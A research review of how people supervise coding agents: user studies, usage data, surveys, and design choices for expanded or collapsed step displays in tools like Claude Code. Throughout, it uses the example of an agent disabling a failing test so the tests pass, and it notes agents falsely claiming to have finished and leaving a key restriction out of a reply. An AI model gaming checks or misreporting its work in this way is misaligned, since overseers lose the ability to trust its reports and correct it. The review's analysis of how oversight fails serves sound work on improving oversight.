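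People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Some of the extra time presumably went into the repair, so another five minutes of checking wouldn't necessarily have found the missed defects.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task immediately after one, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second group had only six people, so the effect may be much smaller than it looks.

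Unlike the previous experiment, *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) varied how the agent's steps were displayed, and it got a much more positive result. Twenty people answered ten multiple-choice questions about what a coding agent had done, where it had gone wrong and why. They saw half of the traces as the ordinary terminal log of the agent OpenCode and half in VibeTrace, which arranges the steps in an interactive diagram. They answered 95% of the questions correctly with VibeTrace and 76% with the log, and took 44 seconds per question instead of 100.

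This is the best evidence so far that organising a trace can help people use it faster and more accurately. But people who are asked what caused an error already know that there was one, and multiple-choice answers narrow down what it might be. A programmer reading a confident final report gets neither hint. The results from VibeTrace and the Magentic-UI checklist are therefore compatible, since a better layout may help people find something they are already looking for but not help them realise that they need to look.

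The diagram can also mark errors in red. One published example highlights a refused web search, an overlong command and an attempt to use an unavailable tool. An agent that disables a failing test might not trigger such an error, because the edit and the next test run would both succeed.

Joshi (2026), in *XAI for Coding Agent Failures*, also told participants that something had gone wrong. Ten developers and ten people in non-technical jobs diagnosed failed runs. The developers identified the cause correctly 42% of the time with the raw trace, 68% with an explanation from a general language model, and 89% with a structured report that included a diagram and suggested fixes. Their confidence rose from 3.2 to 6.1 out of 7.

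The report gave people a proposed cause, so their accuracy depended heavily on whether that cause was right. In a separate test, the software had classified 26 of 32 failures correctly. The experiment doesn't show how people would have responded to the six it misclassified. The paper is also inconsistent about how many failures were planning failures. Its table lists one out of 32, but its discussion gives 43.8%. I would therefore give the VibeTrace result more weight.

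Some other studies are less relevant to the question. In *AgentStepper* (2026), twelve people interpreted agent traces and looked for bugs in the agent program itself. *TraceView* (2026) collected design feedback from five researchers and didn't test whether its diagrams helped people find errors.

### Expanded or collapsed steps

A literature search up to early December 2026 found no experiment that randomly assigned people to see agent steps either expanded or collapsed and changed nothing else. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues didn't compare Magentic-UI's expanded and collapsed steps. Yan and colleagues changed the layout, navigation and amount of visible text all at once. The RETRACE experiment by Felder and colleagues comes close, but it collapsed reasoning text instead of agent actions.

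There is more evidence about what people want. In *ReUseIt* (2025), people using web agents asked for short messages with more detail on request. Participants in the Magentic-UI studies also wanted an overview they could expand. The developers whom Yan and colleagues interviewed before building VibeTrace doubted summaries written by the agent and preferred a record of what it actually did. These preferences don't show which display would help people catch more errors.

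A direct test would have to be much larger than the Magentic-UI studies. Suppose people detect 54% of wrong outputs with one display, as they did in the checklist study, and 65% with the other. An experiment would need about 310 judgements of wrong outputs per display to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The checklist study had 24. If each person judged two wrong outputs on each display, the experiment would need about 155 people, and possibly more because judgements from the same person tend to be similar.

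## What usage records and surveys show about checking

In most of the experiments so far, people knew their job was to judge the AI's output. Usage records and surveys cover ordinary work, where people decide for themselves whether to check.

In Anthropic's February 2026 analysis of Claude Code, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving any of its actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who had reached 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping.

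Anthropic suggests that experienced users stop approving each action and instead watch the agent, stepping in when something goes wrong. That's plausible, but the extra interruptions could also be a side effect of automatic approval. People who approve each action can stop the agent by rejecting a request, while people who have turned requests off have to interrupt it. For example, if a new user sees two requests per turn and rejects 3% of them, about 6% of turns would include a rejection. Together with the 5% of turns that include an interruption, the new user would step in during up to 11% of turns, compared with 9% for the experienced user.

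Many interruptions are also unrelated to errors. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in about 32%. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came when the user already had enough help. Claude sorted the interruptions into these groups, and the researchers could not read the sessions because of privacy rules.

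The rise in automatic approval has several possible causes too. Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default at the time, so some people may have taken a while to change the setting. The figures cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have differed from other users from the start.

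### Approving 97% of requests

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission, for example to run a command. Anthropic thinks many users approve requests by reflex, though it acknowledges that most requests are probably safe.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself show overreliance. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful. A careful user might reject all 10, along with 20 harmless ones they didn't want. A careless user might approve all 10 and reject 30 harmless ones. Both approve 97% of requests, but overreliance, measured as the share of harmful requests approved, is 0% for the careful user and 100% for the careless one.

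To tell them apart, someone would have to label each request as right or wrong without knowing what the user decided. Records of how long the user looked at the request, whether they opened any details, and whether they later had to undo the action would also help. The labels would still not cover the agent's output. A user can correctly allow an agent to run the tests and then accept broken code when the tests pass.

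The 97% figure also excludes many of the agent's actions, because people can tell Claude Code to stop asking for permission. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a request, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests turned off. The figure may therefore include few or no requests from the people who check least.

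Users treated plans very differently, rejecting 39% of those that the agent asked them to approve. A plan covers the whole task before the agent does the work, so reading it may be a better use of time than reading one command. But people also reject plans without finding an error, because they prefer a different approach.

### A dangerous command in the middle of a session

Anthropic also ran a test in which it knew the right answer. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. Only 143 (13.6%) rejected the command, so the overreliance rate for this one kind of error was 86.4%.

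That is much stronger evidence than the 97%, but the setting probably made the testers less careful. They weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose, and they may have assumed the test environment was safe. Anthropic also doesn't report how often they rejected harmless requests. If they did so about 3% of the time, like ordinary users, they could tell dangerous requests from safe ones somewhat, but not well.

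People caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The drop looks like fatigue or habit, but it could also reflect differences between testers. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who click through requests without reading them reach the fiftieth sooner.

Anthropic has an interest in these results. It published them in a post announcing that an automated check would replace most permission requests by default, and it reported there that teams using the new setting produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). In February, it had also used its usage records to argue against rules requiring people to approve every action. The figures may still be accurate, and a figure of 90% instead of 97% wouldn't change the conclusion much. But outsiders can't inspect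 the data, and Anthropic chose which figures to publish.

### Sessions that seem to succeed

Approving work quickly might be sensible if most approved work turned out well. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closest to measuring whether it does. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model read each transcript and judged whether the person had achieved their goal. A session counted as a verified success only if there was also firm evidence, such as passing tests, saved code or the user's explicit confirmation.

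Sessions with apparent novices reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for those with users rated intermediate or higher. This may mean that people who know the subject catch more errors. But the ratings of expertise and success came from the same transcripts, and the model rated expertise partly by whether users corrected the agent and what they asked it to verify.

Overreliance can also appear as success in this kind of evidence. If an agent disabled a failing test and the user thanked it and saved its code, the session would probably look like a verified success. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't see real-world outcomes, such as whether anyone used the code.

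*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites a study by Baumann and colleagues of 6,000 sessions, in which only 44% of the code written by agents survived into the final version that developers saved. People evidently replace a lot of what an agent writes, or have the agent replace it, so approving an agent's action doesn't mean they accept the finished work. The figure doesn't measure how much of the discarded or surviving code was correct.

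Public records could eventually help researchers study checking. *AgentLogs* (2026) collects logs from agents on the code-sharing site GitHub, including the developer's request, each action and the outcome. The paper describes an earlier collection as biased towards successful sessions, partly because developers had to install a logging tool to take part. But even a complete log of an agent's actions won't show which ones the developer read.

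### How practitioners say they check agents

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then ran a survey based on the interviews. The answers below are from the 107 people who completed the questions on permissions and oversight. People could choose more than one answer.

| How people oversee an agent | Share |
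|---|---|
| Interrupt, redirect or stop it when necessary | 69.2% |
| Check the result at the end | 52.3% |
| Set limits in advance | 50.5% |
| Let it run with little active monitoring | 40.2% |
| Review changes step by step | 30.8% |
| Watch which files it reads | 26.2% |

More people check at the end than at each step. This seems to favour a collapsed display, but people may check at the end because their tools make the steps tedious to follow. Hiding file names, a change that some Claude Code users have disputed, would remove useful information for the 26.2% who watch which files the agent reads.

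The interviews give a better idea of when people look closely. One person pays much more attention to the agent's requests to write something, especially unexpected ones. Another steps in when the agent reports an action without showing the changes. Several are more careful at work than on personal projects, or when the agent is running outside an isolated environment that would limit the damage it could do.

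Users look less closely after the agent has done well several times, or when they are in a hurry. One interviewee with three hours left before a deadline said, "I'm not going to read anything." Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. In the survey, 42.1% said they sometimes cut short or skip their review of the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information, but 57.9% wanted a lasting record of what the agent had done. People may want the details available for when something goes wrong, even if they rarely read them.

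Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. They found that 64% often approve at least one of seven types of agent action without close review. This is a fairly broad measure, since it would include a developer who closely reviews everything except web requests. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords or other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

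Developers who carefully review most or all of the agent's code were nearly as likely as the others to often approve some type of action without close review (61% compared with 67%, a difference that could be due to chance). An agent can read a password file or delete data without leaving any sign in the code, so even careful review of the finished code can't catch it. Only 20% of developers said they log or audit the agent's actions.

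About 41% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they often encounter agents that claim to have finished when parts are missing or broken. 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the amount of code agents produce.

Both surveys relied on volunteers. Wu and colleagues kept 203 of 583 submissions and discarded most of the others because people had finished too quickly. This probably improved the data, but the remaining respondents were all willing to spend at least 12 or 13 minutes describing how they check their work, so they may be more careful than other developers.

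### The public and knowledge workers

Outside software, people more often check an answer against another source. The US survey by Kelley and colleagues, which covered 1,503 people in May 2025, included an open question about whether, why and how they check AI output. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer, 75% said they check at least sometimes, but only 13% said they always do. About a quarter described comparing AI output with other sources, most often through a search engine. A few said they asked a second AI or a human expert.

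People checked because they had seen the AI make mistakes, because the topic mattered, or because an error would embarrass them. Those who didn't check often said the task was unimportant or they trusted the AI. One said, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step." Another had checked at first but came to trust the AI more over time.

About 11% said they check when something looks suspicious or contradicts what they already know. This saves effort, but Kelley and colleagues point out that it misses errors that are hard to spot, such as the made-up ticket price in the Magentic-UI study.

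*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers who used generative AI at work at least once a week. The workers described 936 real examples of using it and reported thinking critically in 59% of them. In their written answers, 125 people mentioned checking the output against clear criteria, such as whether code ran or a text met a client's requirements. Another 114 mentioned comparing it with outside sources, and only 23 mentioned checking the sources the AI had cited.

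The 59% covers all the critical thinking that participants reported, including setting goals and improving the prompt, so it isn't the share of outputs they checked. Someone could also think carefully about a text's tone without checking its facts. Participants read examples of critical thinking before they answered, which helped them understand the question but may have encouraged them to report more of it.

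People who had more confidence in the AI's ability to do a task reported less critical thinking, and people who had more confidence in their own ability reported more. The first result suggests that people check less when they trust the AI. The second fits the idea that people check more when checking is easier, since someone who knows the subject can usually check an answer faster and fix any errors. However, both results are correlations, and people who are sure of themselves may also be more likely to call themselves critical thinkers.

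### Researchers who run the code

In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) analysed 506 accounts from a 2025 survey, mostly by researchers at US universities, whose errors could end up in published science. Each person described one recent task and how they had decided whether the AI's code was acceptable.

| Check mentioned | Share of accounts |
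|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Inspected its output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Inspected a plot or other visual output | 16.2% |
| Compared it with a known result | 7.5% |
| Used automated tests | 2.8% |
| Asked a colleague to review it | 2.0% |

The most common check was also the easiest, which was to run the code. Running code shows whether it crashes, but not whether it merged two datasets correctly or used the right formula. One researcher admitted that as code got longer and more complicated, they read less of it and increasingly just ran it to see what happened.

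A quick look is enough for some tasks, such as checking that the AI has made a chart's lines thicker. Accounts of mathematical and scientific computing more often included several checks, such as working out a value by hand as well as running the code. O'Brien and colleagues therefore don't conclude that researchers check too little.

People's confidence in their evaluation of the AI's output had no clear relationship with which checks they reported or how many. It correlated more closely with their confidence in the AI (0.33) and in their ability to do the task alone (0.30). Someone who feels sure that they have evaluated the code properly may therefore mainly be expressing trust in the AI.

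These researchers mostly used chatbots. Only seven of the 506 named Claude Code as their main tool, so the results apply more to people who copy code from a conversation than to people who supervise an agent. Running the code was the most popular check in this study, but it is less useful as an independent check when an agent can run the code itself.

### What people say and what they do

In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 47.7% of practitioners said they read permission requests carefully. In Anthropic's test, 13.6% of participants rejected a clearly dangerous command. If half of them had been reading carefully, more should have noticed the danger. The two groups differed in many ways, but the practitioners' answers are also hard to reconcile with each other, since 70.1% said elsewhere in the survey that they pay close attention to permissions.

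The public's survey answers are easier to reconcile with recorded behaviour. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, about 39% of participants opened at least one of the chatbot's sources, while 75% of people surveyed by Kelley and colleagues said they check at least sometimes. But someone who checks one answer in twenty can truthfully say "sometimes" and still not open a source during a short experiment. People can also check an answer with a search engine or from memory, which Kim and colleagues' click records wouldn't capture.

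People may exaggerate how much they check because checking sounds responsible, but they can also leave things out. Only 2.8% of the accounts O'Brien and colleagues collected mention automated tests, yet 28.7% of the same people said elsewhere in the survey that they regularly use unit tests, a common kind of automated test. They may not run tests on the AI's code, or they may not have thought to mention them.

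None of these surveys can measure overreliance, because the researchers didn't know which outputs were wrong. Someone who checks every answer badly may accept more errors than someone who checks only the risky ones well. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment left most of the hidden defects in place, yet they could truthfully have said in a survey that they check the agent's work.

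### Effort, trust and habit

A good deal of this behaviour makes sense if people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. They check less when they are tired or short of time, and skip it when little is at stake. Agents also produce a lot to read. In Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions, each user message led to about ten actions and 2,400 words of output on average. Reading that much takes about ten minutes, while the typical turn in the company's February analysis lasted 45 seconds.

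Approving requests without reading them can make sense. If it takes five seconds to read a request, reading 1,000 of them takes 83 minutes. Suppose one of them is harmful and a careful reader has a 90% chance of catching it. By the earlier formula, reading them all is worthwhile only if the harmful one would do damage equivalent to more than about 93 minutes of work. Deleting a customer database would certainly do that much damage, but overwriting a scratch file might not.

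Growing trust explains other parts of the pattern. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 31.8% of respondents said they watch an agent less closely after it has performed reliably. Trust fits within the verification-cost explanation, as the earlier formula showed, but people who rarely check may have poor grounds for their trust.

Trust alone can't easily explain why people reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests from the same agent. Neither account easily explains Wu and colleagues' finding that developers working on safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone, reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did. Higher stakes should have made them more careful. Perhaps they rely on later reviews or other protections, but Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers in general used more safeguards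 when they gave agents more freedom.

Developers who had heard of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were also more likely to approve some actions without close review (70%, compared with 43% of the others). The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users could both hear about more incidents and approve more actions. Habit may be part of the reason. One person Salerno and colleagues interviewed worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. The researchers therefore warn against treating repeated approval as a sign of what the user wants.

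If usage records included more than the final click, they could show whether people miss errors because checking takes too much time or because of trust or habit. A company could ask volunteers to let it plant a few harmless errors in their agent's work, then record whether they opened the relevant step and whether they caught the error. If people caught more errors when the evidence was quicker to read, that would support the first explanation. If they caught fewer after a long run of good work, with the display and the difficulty unchanged, trust or habit would be the more likely cause.

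## Choosing between expanded and collapsed step displays

In early 2026, Claude Code users noticed that the agent no longer named the files it had read. According to a blog post by Tessl, which makes a package manager for agent skills, the old display listed each file by name, with the number of lines read from it. In the new display, users saw only a count, such as "Read 3 files", until they pressed a key to see the rest. The blogger Yoshi traced the change to version 2.1.20, released on 27 January.

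Anthropic (2026) mentions collapsed groups in its changelog for that version, but only to note that the tense changes from "Reading" while the agent works to "Read" when it finishes. Readers could not have learned from that entry that the names were gone.

### The argument over file names

Boris Cherny, who works on Claude Code, defended the change on Hacker News in February, posting as bcherny. He wrote that the model could work alone for less than 30 seconds before going wrong when the product launched, but now often ran for minutes, hours or days. Longer runs produce more output, and users had complained about the amount. The agent also runs in a terminal, a text window where space is limited and rendering is sometimes slow. Anthropic's staff had used the new display for over a month before its release. Cherny says most users preferred it, but he gives no figures.

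In the earlier formula, he is arguing that *a*, the chance that the agent is right, and *c*, the cost of reading everything, have both risen. Both changes make a full check less worthwhile. But an agent has more chances to go wrong in a longer run. If each step is right 99.9% of the time, a run of 60 steps is free of mistakes 94% of the time, and a run of 1,000 steps only 37%.

Many of the users who objected wanted only the file names, which take a second or two to read. One said that seeing the names had often let them interrupt Claude and give it more context before it wasted thousands of tokens. A chief technology officer said that in a complex company's code, files containing the word "payment" can belong to different parts of the business, and that this led agents astray at least once a day. This user wanted to see what Claude was reading in the first three seconds, then switch to another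 task.

Cat Wu, Anthropic's head of product for Claude Code, used to work in a similar way. In an interview that Willison published, she recalled often refusing requests from the tool's first version and asking whether it had checked a particular file. That version used a much weaker model, so her account also fits Cherny's point that agents used to need closer watching.

Anthropic responded by revising verbose mode, which had shown much more of the agent's output. The mode now showed file paths, and users had to press Ctrl+O to see the model's thinking and other details. Some users didn't realise this and kept saying that verbose mode showed far too much. Cherny agreed that the company probably should have renamed it.

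The revision left the purpose of the default line unclear. One user asked what useful information a line like "Read 4 files" gave. Cherny replied that it was a balance and that Anthropic didn't want to hide everything. Another user asked whether the number of files could ever show that Claude was on the right track. It usually can't, because "Read 3 files" looks the same whether the agent read the right files or the wrong ones.

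A screen-reader user who is chief technology officer of an accessibility company told Boris Cherny that the change left a choice between no information and far too much. Sighted people can skip text they don't need, but a screen reader speaks every line in turn. The old file paths had been a usable middle ground. Cherny recommended the revised verbose mode. The user then asked whether that mode would show only the paths, since any extra text makes the agent harder to follow.

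This dispute is weak evidence about overreliance. People who comment on a change are often the ones it annoyed, and Anthropic's staff aren't typical users either. Neither side counted the mistakes people caught with each display.

On 17 February, in version 2.1.45, Anthropic restored some of the detail users had asked for. A collapsed group now shows the current file or search pattern under its summary line while the agent is working on it. According to *Show File in Collapsed Read*, the documentation for an independent patch, the name disappears when the line collapses. The change therefore helps people who are watching the agent work, but not those who come back later.

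### Hiding the model's reasoning

Claude Code soon showed less of the model's reasoning as well. Anthropic's weekly list of changes, *Week 14 · March 30* (2026), says that thinking summaries are now off by default in interactive sessions, though users can restore them with a setting. A user's notes, *Claude Code Configuration*, explain that this reduces delays and doesn't change how much the model thinks. The notes also warn that transcripts saved on the user's computer then lack the raw thinking. This goes further than collapsing a step, because a user who wants to read the thinking later may have no saved copy.

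Shopifreaks' *Anthropic developers grow uneasy over Claude Code autonomy and hidden chain-of-thought reasoning* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg report about workshops in London, where some developers worried about Claude Code's hidden reasoning and about accountability for agents that work with little supervision. Wu told Bloomberg that the system was "incredibly secure", but that addresses a different concern, since secure software can still write the wrong code.

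The reasoning can be useful even if it doesn't accurately reflect how the model reached its answer. One user in the Hacker News discussion had often seen Claude write that it needed to look at several things to understand a problem, and then not look at them. Users can spot this by comparing Claude's stated plan with what it did.

Hidden reasoning can also contain a fact that the user needs. *Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026) describes an online shopper who wanted to return one item and cancel another, but the system could cancel only the entire order. One agent explained this, and the user decided not to cancel. Another agent noted relevant context in its hidden reasoning but didn't mention the restriction in its reply, and the user confirmed the cancellation.

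Showing all of the agent's thoughts might have prevented this, but only if the user read them. It would be much easier for the agent to state the restriction in its reply.

### What other agents show by default

Other companies have made different choices, according to their documentation and, for Magentic-UI, the February 2026 study of it.

| Agent | Default display | How users change it |
|---|---|---|
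| Claude Code | Collapsed | Ctrl+O shows details |
| Qwen Code | Expanded | Ctrl+O switches to a compact view |
| Dreadnode's agent | Collapsed | Ctrl+O shows details |
| Magentic-UI | Expanded, with summaries of groups | Users can collapse a group |

In its undated planning document, Qwen argues that new users need to see everything to build trust, and that a compact default may make sense once the product matures. It attributes Claude Code's compact default to experienced users who already trust the tool. These reasons have little to do with catching errors, and people who trust an agent may be the ones who most need to see a surprising step.

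Qwen's compact view always shows errors and requests for confirmation in full, which is a useful safeguard. However, it could still have hidden the edit by the agent that disabled a failing test, because the edit itself didn't cause an error.

Dreadnode, a security company, advises users to expand the output when something has gone wrong. That works if the agent crashes, but people often have to look at the steps to notice a problem. Snowflake's *CoCo CLI keyboard shortcuts* describes an intermediate choice, a command-line agent that lets users cycle through compact, expanded and transcript views.

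The code editor Cursor also stopped showing the names of files its agent had read, apparently by accident. In the forum thread *In 2.3 the "Read" tool calls are missing filename in chat*, from around January 2026, a user reported that the name appeared while the agent was reading a file but disappeared afterwards. The reply called this a likely regression and promised to pass it to the team to fix, whereas Anthropic introduced much the same behaviour a month later as an improvement.

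### Do people open hidden details?

Cherny described Claude Code's design as *progressive disclosure*, which means showing a short version first and more detail on request. *Progressive Disclosure* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018) recommends this approach, based on a study of a program that rated how positive or negative a text was. One version of the program showed only a gauge for the whole text, while the other also coloured each word by its effect on the gauge.

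In Springer and Whittaker's first study, 100 online workers tried two versions of a program, one with coloured words. They expected that version to perform better, but no longer thought so after using it. Their comments suggested that the colours were distracting and undermined their simple ideas of how the program worked. After a second study, Springer and Whittaker proposed starting with simplified feedback that hides possible errors, so that users can first form a working idea of the system.

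For someone supervising an agent, hiding errors is a drawback. The program's mood ratings were off by about 16 points out of 100 on average, and the gauge may have made a better impression partly because it concealed the reasons. People know how they feel, so they could recognise a wrong rating without an explanation, whereas a programmer often can't recognise a wrong result so easily. The first study also compared two fixed displays, so it doesn't show whether people would open details that a program had hidden.

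A more recent experiment is closer to agent work. *HANSEL* (Zhang and Nam, 2026) presents a display for checking web agents that picks out the pages and snippets behind an answer. The pages are live and keep settings such as search filters, so a user who notices that an agent searched for hotels in the wrong city can change the city on the page and see the right results. In a study with 14 participants, the display significantly reduced the time people took and their perceived effort.

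That is good reason to think people can use selected evidence more quickly than a full log. It doesn't establish that they catch more errors, and the earlier Magentic-UI checklist saved time without helping people catch more. A selection from the agent's own trace also can't include a page that the agent should have visited but didn't.

How often people open hidden material depends on what it is. In the earlier experiments, people usually ignored a chatbot's citations and sources, but when each claim had only two short documents, one click away in the same window, most people opened them all. People judging agent runs from a summary opened the full trace at most 14 times in 105 judgements, even though their only task was to find out whether the answer was right.

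The documents were probably popular because they were short, relevant and easy to reach. A long trace is none of these. A user told Cherny that Ctrl+O expanded only the last four messages and hid the rest behind another shortcut, so opening a full trace may take more than one key press. Cherny promised to raise the number. He didn't say how often Claude Code users press Ctrl+O at all, which would be very useful to know.

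Springer and Whittaker discuss a theory that people rely on quick impressions when a system does what they expect, and think about the details only when it surprises them. If that is right, a summary has to include whatever would surprise the reader, and a count of files rarely includes that.

### A trace with 60 steps

A calculation with assumed numbers shows how much a reader's chance of catching an error depends on the summary. Suppose an agent's trace has 60 steps in six groups of ten, and one step contains an error. The reader has 120 seconds, takes 8 seconds to read each step, and has a 90% chance of noticing the error if they read the faulty step.

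With the expanded display, the reader gets through 15 of the 60 steps. If the error is equally likely to be in any of the 60, the reader has a 25% chance of reading the faulty step and a 0.9 × 25% = 22.5% chance of detecting the error.

With the collapsed display, the reader spends 30 seconds on the six summaries and has time to open one group and read its ten steps. The detection rate is 0.9 times the chance of picking the right group:

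| Chance of picking the right group | Detection rate, collapsed | Detection rate, expanded |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5% | 22.5% |
| 17% (random choice) | 15% | 22.5% |
| 25% | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| 50% | 45% | 22.5% |
| 80% | 72% | 22.5% |

The collapsed display is therefore better only if its summaries give the reader more than a 25% chance of opening the right group. If the summaries contain only counts, the reader's choice may be close to random, and the expanded display would be better. Good summaries can more than triple the detection rate.

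The first row shows that a misleading summary is worse than a useless one. If an agent describes disabling a test as "cleaned up the test file", a reader may open that group less often than if they chose groups at random. An agent that doesn't realise it has made a mistake could easily write such a summary.

Adding information to the summaries also makes them slower to read. If each takes 7 seconds instead of 5, the reader has time for only nine steps of the chosen group, and the break-even chance rises from 25% to 28%. At 10 seconds each, the reader has time for seven steps, and the break-even chance is 36%. A few file names are therefore probably worth including, but a paragraph for every group may not be.

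The calculation leaves out skimming, which would help the expanded display. At 2 seconds per step, the reader would get through all 60. If skimming revealed the error 40% of the time, the collapsed display would have to lead the reader to the right group at least 44% of the time to do as well. A skimmer could plausibly spot a line that disables a test, but would be much less likely to notice a wrong formula.

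The calculation also assumes that everyone opens a group. If only a quarter of readers did, even summaries with an 80% chance of success would give a detection rate of 18%. But people who won't click may not read an expanded trace either. If only a quarter of them did, the expanded display's detection rate would be about 6%.

More time makes the choice less important. With 480 seconds, someone could read all 60 steps in the expanded display and detect the error 90% of the time. With the collapsed display, they would have time to read 56 steps after the summaries, and would detect the error 84% of the time if they chose those steps at random. In practice people have less time, especially when they run several agents at once.

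### What a summary line should contain

A useful summary line looks different when something has gone wrong. The earlier summary of the agent fixing date tests gave only counts. With made-up file names, a better version might be:

> Read test_dates.py, parser.py and sample_dates.csv
>
> Changed 2 lines in parser.py
>
> Changed test_dates.py: **1 failing test now skipped**
>
> Tests: 39 passed, 1 skipped (first run: 37 passed, 3 failed)

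This summary has four lines instead of three, and a programmer could find the problem without opening anything. In the 60-step calculation, a summary like this would work even better than the table suggests, because it can show the error itself.

The table below gives the reasons for each type of information. "Tested" means that an experiment compared displays with and without the feature. "Inferred" means that the recommendation is based on reasoning, users' accounts or observed mistakes.

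| Include in the summary | Reason | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Names of files, websites and searches | The user may know where the agent should be looking | Inferred |
| What each edit changed | "Edited 2 files" doesn't distinguish a repair from a disabled test | Inferred |
| Results before and after, including skipped checks | "No tests fail" can be true of broken code | Inferred |
| Information the agent couldn't find | The agent may have estimated it, as with the aquarium's youth ticket price | Inferred |
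| Requirements and assumptions | The user may disagree with an assumption | Tested in the Magentic-UI checklist: faster, but no more errors found |

File names are easy to add to a collapsed line. The patch described in *Show File in Collapsed Read* changes "Read 3 files" to a line that also lists the three paths, and does the same for search patterns. According to its documentation, Claude Code already has this information and discards it when the line collapses. When the agent reads more than three files, the patch shows only the last one and the number of others. It might be better to show the most unusual file first, such as one outside the folder where the agent was supposed to work, but this too is only an inference.

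Software should write these lines from the recorded tool calls where it can, instead of asking the agent to describe its work (inferred). It can reliably report which file changed and how many tests the agent skipped. It can't always determine why a change matters, so a language model may still need to write some lines. A link to the recorded step would let the reader check those lines.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues recommend helping users review what a list of actions leaves out, including information the agent couldn't find, sources it didn't investigate, and decisions that mattered but weren't important enough to interrupt the user for. A summary could show these better than even a fully expanded trace. If an agent never opened the appetiser section of a recipe site, the trace would contain no faulty step to read, but a summary line such as "Checked 1 of 3 sections" would reveal the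 gap.

Claude Code also has a feature called "You should know", off by default, that looks for things the user may have missed. According to Anthropic's documentation, a side agent occasionally rereads the conversation and shows a short note, for example about a tradeoff that Claude chose without mentioning it. In the 60-step example, a note that pointed to the right group half the time would double the expanded display's detection rate.

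However, the side agent uses the same model as the main agent and can't open files or run commands. It could flag a disabled test in the conversation, but it may repeat the main agent's mistake about a formula. Users could also take the absence of a note to mean that the work is correct. The feature is promising but still needs a test that counts the errors people find with and without it.

### When to show full steps

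The case for an expanded display is simplest when the trace is short enough to read in full (inferred). A reader with 120 seconds who spends 8 seconds per step can read up to 15 steps. Summarizing a trace that short would save little time and could hide the error. A program could expand short traces and collapse long ones automatically, but it should count lines of text as well as steps, because steps vary widely in length. The ten steps in the date-test example came to about 1,100 lines.

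Edits to tests or other checks, deletions, changes to permissions, and anything sent to another person should be expanded even in a long trace (inferred). A mistake in one of these steps can do lasting damage or make other mistakes harder to detect. The Excel agent similarly pauses at changes to data or formulas, but its experiment tested the pauses together with several other features. Reading and searching steps can usually stay collapsed as long as their names are visible. Anthropic already offers something close to this in Claude Code, with a panel that shows code changes beside the conversation as the agent makes them.

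Users should also see an action in full before they approve it (inferred). In October, Anthropic (2026) changed a list of recently blocked actions so that users can't approve an action they can't read in full, even if only because their terminal window is too short. This seems sensible, because a command can start harmlessly and end by deleting files. But most testers in the company's study approved a clearly dangerous command, so making the text available isn't enough to make people read it.

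When users already know that the agent failed, they need more detail, but not necessarily the raw log. In the VibeTrace experiment, which used multiple-choice questions and had only 20 participants, a diagram helped people explain failures faster and more accurately than an ordinary terminal log. Expanding everything after a failure is therefore probably less helpful than showing a diagram.

Users should be able to choose how much they see of each type of output (inferred). Several people in the Hacker News discussion asked for separate settings for file names, reasoning and command output. No single default would suit everyone, and the screen-reader user needs only file paths. But most people will probably never change the settings, so the default still needs to be good.

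### Watching live and reviewing at the end

Someone watching an agent work is mainly trying to avoid wasted time. Suppose a run takes ten minutes and the agent has a 10% chance of starting in the wrong part of the code. If the file names appear immediately, a user might need 3 seconds to spot 80% of these mistakes from them. This saves up to 0.1 × 0.8 × 600 = 48 seconds per run on average. If the user had to watch for a minute before seeing a useful name, the check would take more time than it saved.

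This supports the request to see names within the first few seconds, but not watching every step. For live supervision, the display should show the agent's plan and the names of the first files or websites it opens, then flag any sudden change of direction (inferred). The plan is especially useful because users can correct it before the agent starts work, although in the earlier experiment with everyday tasks, users sometimes made a good plan worse by editing it.

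Users also need to be able to interrupt without losing much time or work. In Claude Code, pressing Esc stops the agent but keeps the work it has done. A user can also type a correction while Claude is running tools and, according to Anthropic, Claude receives it as soon as those tools finish. A false alarm then causes only a short delay, so users can raise a concern before they are certain.

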